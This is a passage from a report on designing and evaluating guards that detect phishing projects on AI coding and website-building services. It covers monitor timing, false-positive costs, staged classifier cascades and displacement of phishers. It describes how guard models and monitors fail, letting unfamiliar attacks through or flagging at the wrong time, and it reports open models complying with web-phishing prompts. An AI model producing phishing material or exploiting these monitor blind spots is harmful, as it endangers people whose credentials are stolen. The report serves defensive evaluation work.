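*PreAct-Bench* offers a method for the second part of the set. It used GPT-5-mini to write pairs of honest and dishonest sequences for the same task, such as running university admissions, and cut off each dishonest one before its first openly unethical act. It also removed telltale wording such as "presented as" and used another model to score how innocent each step looked in isolation. Human raters then judged a sample, seeing one sequence at a time because comparing the two would have revealed the answer.

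The human raters in *PreAct-Bench* averaged an F1 of 0.91, while three sizes of Qwen3Guard averaged only 0.18 to 0.26. A guard that called everything dishonest would have scored 0.67. General-purpose models did better, and GPT-5.4 reached 0.82. The human score is somewhat inflated, because *PreAct-Bench* dropped raters whose F1 was below 0.3, and the remaining raters agreed only moderately. A builder of a phishing test should also ask raters about single steps, a task *PreAct-Bench* left to a model, and keep only the projects in which they find no suspicious step.

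#### Sources, languages and length

For the third part, the builder has to hold out whole sources. In *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?*, Majhi, Gupta and colleagues (2025) trained small classifiers to recognise prompts that try to get round a model's restrictions. On a random split of nine collections, the best of them had a near-perfect score and matched a much larger model. When the researchers trained on four collections and tested on the other five, every small classifier's F1 fell below 0.43.

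Native speakers should write the conversations in other languages, because a translation keeps the structure of the English original. The guard may need a different threshold for each language, since the same one can produce different false positive rates.

For long conversations, Pramod and colleagues inserted a harmless request into each gap between harmful steps with probability one half. A phishing test could do the same with requests for recipes or cover letters, which real customers mix with their projects.

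#### Requests the model refuses

The test should also record which requests the model would have refused without the guard. Pramod and colleagues made copies of harmful conversations in which the model refused at the first harmful step. With most of the models tested, monitors told to judge the model's actions still flagged 28% to 48% of these copies. Such flags may be useful for reviewing accounts, but they don't prevent any harmful output, because the model has already refused. To measure what a guard adds, a builder should report its recall on the requests that the model answers.

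### Whether the guard acted in time

A guard that flags a phishing conversation after the last reply has classified it correctly but prevented nothing. The test therefore needs to mark where each phishing project begins to differ from its legitimate counterpart and which reply makes the page usable. The guard acts in time if its first flag comes between those two points and stops that reply.

Pramod and colleagues scored monitors in a similar way, on conversations in which a model carries out a harmful task step by step. In one conversation, the model drafts a phishing email at message 14, commits to sending it at message 25, and mails the stolen passwords to the attacker at message 68. A monitor got credit if its first flag came from message 25 to message 68. When the monitors were allowed to flag up to 10% of harmless conversations, most caught 78% to 96% of the harmful ones, but they raised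 their first flag inside the credited window in only 14% to 50% of the harmful conversations.

Nearly all the other first flags came too early. Many were on preparatory steps that did no direct harm. Some missed the window only narrowly, since allowing four extra messages before it raised the scores of five monitors by 14 to 27 percentage points. The start of the window is also uncertain. A language model marked it, and when a second model marked 40 of the conversations, the two chose the same message in 67.5% of them.

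If the guard flags a phisher's conversation while it is still identical to an honest developer's, it would have stopped the honest developer as well. The early flag does keep the phisher from getting the page, but it shows that the guard tends to flag sign-in pages in general.

*StepShield* (Felicia, Sasindran and colleagues, 2026) tested a guard made of 847 fixed rules on coding agents that at some step begin to do something unauthorised, such as copying out private data. The guard caught 86% of them. Of those it caught, only 23% triggered their first alarm within three steps after the violation began, which is no better than raising alarms at random times. More than three-quarters of the alarms came while the agent was still doing legitimate work. Multiplying the two rates gives a timely alarm in about 20% of all the harmful runs.

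A builder can report the shares of phishing attempts that the guard missed, flagged too early, flagged in time and flagged too late, which add up to 100%. A service that hosts the finished page can count some late flags as successes because it can still refuse to publish the page, but a chatbot can't do this if the customer has already copied the code.

### Matching the response to the harm of an error

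*TWGuard* reports that, in deployment, false positives can substantially worsen user experience and raise maintenance costs. How much harm they do depends on how the service responds to a flag.

Suppose a response does harm C to an honest customer and prevents harm B when the customer is a phisher. If p is the chance that the customer is a phisher, acting is better than doing nothing when p × B is greater than (1 − p) × C, which means when:

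p > C / (B + C)

The units in the next table are invented, with the full harm of a phishing page set at 100.

| Response | Harm to an honest customer | C | B | Worth doing above |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Ask for proof of brand ownership | Short delay | 2 | 80 | 2.4% |
| Withhold publication | Missed launch date | 10 | 90 | 10% |
| Refuse to continue | Unfinished project | 30 | 90 | 25% |
| Suspend the account | Loss of every project | 500 | 100 | 83% |

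With a precision of 2.3%, even asking every flagged customer for proof would be slightly too much trouble. With 49%, the service could justify the first three responses but not suspension. But precision is an average, and customers whose score barely reaches the threshold are less likely to be phishers than those with higher scores. The service should therefore calculate p separately for each score range and apply the strongest responses to the highest range.

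The table compares each response with doing nothing, but a service usually chooses between two responses. Refusing a phisher prevents 10 more units of harm than asking for proof, while refusing an honest customer causes 28 more. Refusal is therefore better only when the probability that the customer is a phisher is above 28/38, or about 74%. Other numbers would move this threshold, but asking for proof is likely to be better than refusing over a wide range, because it stops most phishers and lets most honest customers continue. It works badly for students and small agencies that can't prove anything, and for unbranded pages, which have no brand owner to ask about.

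Human review disrupts customers little if they can keep working in the meantime, but it takes staff time. At five minutes per case, the 4,092 flags in the first example would take 341 hours, and the 196 flags at the stricter threshold would take about 16. Reviewers also make mistakes. If they confirm 90% of the phishers and wrongly confirm 5% of the honest customers, they will correctly confirm about 86 of the 4,092 flags and wrongly confirm about 200. Only 30% of the people they confirm would be phishers, far too few to justify suspension. Review works much better when the guard is fairly precise, or when the reviewer can see evidence that the guard lacked, such as the page's destination or proof of ownership.

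### Two cheap stages before a costly one

Running a language model over the whole exchange at every prompt is slow and expensive. A service can run two cheaper checks first and pass on only what they flag. In this invented example, the first stage is a probe or a set of rules, the second is a small text classifier, and the third is the language model. The service acts only on what the third stage flags.

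| | Honest conversations | Phishing conversations | Time for this stage |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| All traffic | 99,900 | 100 | – |
| Sent on by the first stage | 9,990 | 99 | 5 ms |
| Sent on by the second stage | 1,998 | 97 | 100 ms |
| Flagged by the third stage | 100 | 94 | 2,000 ms |

Together, the three stages have a precision of about 48% and an average delay of 57 milliseconds. About 98% of conversations never reach the third stage, so those customers wait at most a tenth of a second. If the language model alone caught 97 phishers and wrongly flagged 0.5% of honest conversations, it would raise about 500 false alarms, its precision would be 16%, and every customer would wait two seconds. The three stages catch three fewer phishers than that but raise about 400 fewer false alarms.

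This gain in precision depends on how much the stages' mistakes differ. If the third stage's false alarms had been unrelated to the first two stages' decisions, only about 10 of the 500 would have remained. If the earlier stages had flagged exactly the same honest customers, all 500 would have remained, and the only benefit would have been speed. *Constitutional Classifiers++* found that two text classifiers' scores agreed more closely with each other than a probe's scores did with a text classifier's. Combining the probe with a classifier also stopped more attacks than combining the two classifiers. It is therefore better to use different kinds of stages than three sizes of the same model.

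The first stage should have a low threshold, because a phishing request it clears is never checked again. In an earlier version with two text classifiers, Anthropic's researchers set the first threshold to send the vast majority of known attacks to the second stage, which then received about 10% of traffic. The small first classifier still accounted for about 77% of the computation because it processed all traffic. A probe removes most of that computation. The final system refused fewer than one in a hundred of the exchanges that its probe sent to the second stage.

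The small classifiers in a pipeline's early stages can fail badly on unfamiliar attacks. When Majhi and colleagues tested a pipeline on new collections, these classifiers confidently labelled 72% of the attacks harmless, so those attacks never reached the last stage. Sending 20% of the prompts to the last stage raised the pipeline's F1 only from 0.44 to 0.57. A service can reduce this risk by ignoring a low score when a user names an often-imitated brand and asks for a form in the same conversation. Checking a random sample of cleared conversations would also help in principle, but at the base rate used here, a 1% sample of 100,000 conversations would contain about one phisher.

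*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes a system that sends a case to a larger, more expensive model only when the probe's score is near its threshold, where the probe is least certain. Past a certain point, sending more cases to the larger model increased the total error, presumably because that model overturned some correct decisions. The differences between the designs were small compared with the uncertainty in the measurements, so builders should use their own data to decide how many cases to send.

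Before the guard starts blocking exchanges, the service can run it silently on live traffic, which is called a shadow deployment. Anthropic measured its 0.05% refusal rate in a month-long shadow deployment of its final system. That rate includes every exchange the guard would have stopped, whether correctly or not. A trial of a phishing guard would show how many exchanges it flags before it affects any customers, but reviewers would also need to read a sample of those exchanges.

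### Whether phishers will simply go elsewhere

A sceptic could accept these calculations and still doubt that the guard is worth its false alarms. Phishing kits are easy to reuse, and anyone with a suitable computer can run an open model without a guard. In GuardPhish, four of the eight open models gave directly usable material in reply to more than 60% of the web-phishing prompts. If every blocked phisher gets an equally good page elsewhere within the hour, the guard annoys honest developers without protecting anyone.

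But phishers seem to care about convenience and quality. The people behind the pages Aikido found on Hugging Face and the campaigns Cofense reported on v0 could have used a kit but chose a hosted website builder. The best hosted model that Ji and colleagues tested also produced working pages about twice as often as the uncensored ones, though many kits worked as well. Kits are less useful for imitating a small credit union or writing in a language they don't cover. Hosted models keep their advantage only while open ones are clearly worse at making web pages, and that gap could close.

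The disagreement is about what share of blocked phishers succeed elsewhere. If it is 80%, the staged guard that stops 94 phishers prevents about 19 phishing pages and raises 100 false alarms. In the table of responses, the benefit of asking for proof falls from 80 to 16, and the service should ask only when the probability of phishing is above 11%. The objection that phishers will go elsewhere therefore makes a guard pointless only if the share is close to 100%, but it does limit how much trouble the guard may cause honest customers. The objection is weaker against a check at publication, which also catches kits and pages from self-hosted models when a phisher uploads them.

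Existing studies compare pages and models but do not track what phishers do after a block. A service could start by recording the address where a blocked project would have sent stolen passwords, then asking other hosts and security companies whether that address later appears on another page. This would give a minimum count of the phishers who go elsewhere, because some will change the address. The service would learn more by introducing the guard at different times for randomly chosen groups of new accounts and comparing how many confirmed phishing pages anywhere on the web trace back to each group. A drop in phishing pages on the service's own platform alone would prove little, since the pages may have moved.

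A controlled study could measure convenience more directly. Researchers could give volunteers without programming experience an invented brand and a closed test network, then randomly assign them a guarded hosted model, a self-hosted model or a kit. If most volunteers with a kit or a self-hosted model had a working page within an hour, the sceptic would be largely right about beginners too. If most gave up, the guard would be preventing real attacks by the least skilled phishers, although it would hardly affect organised groups that already own kits.
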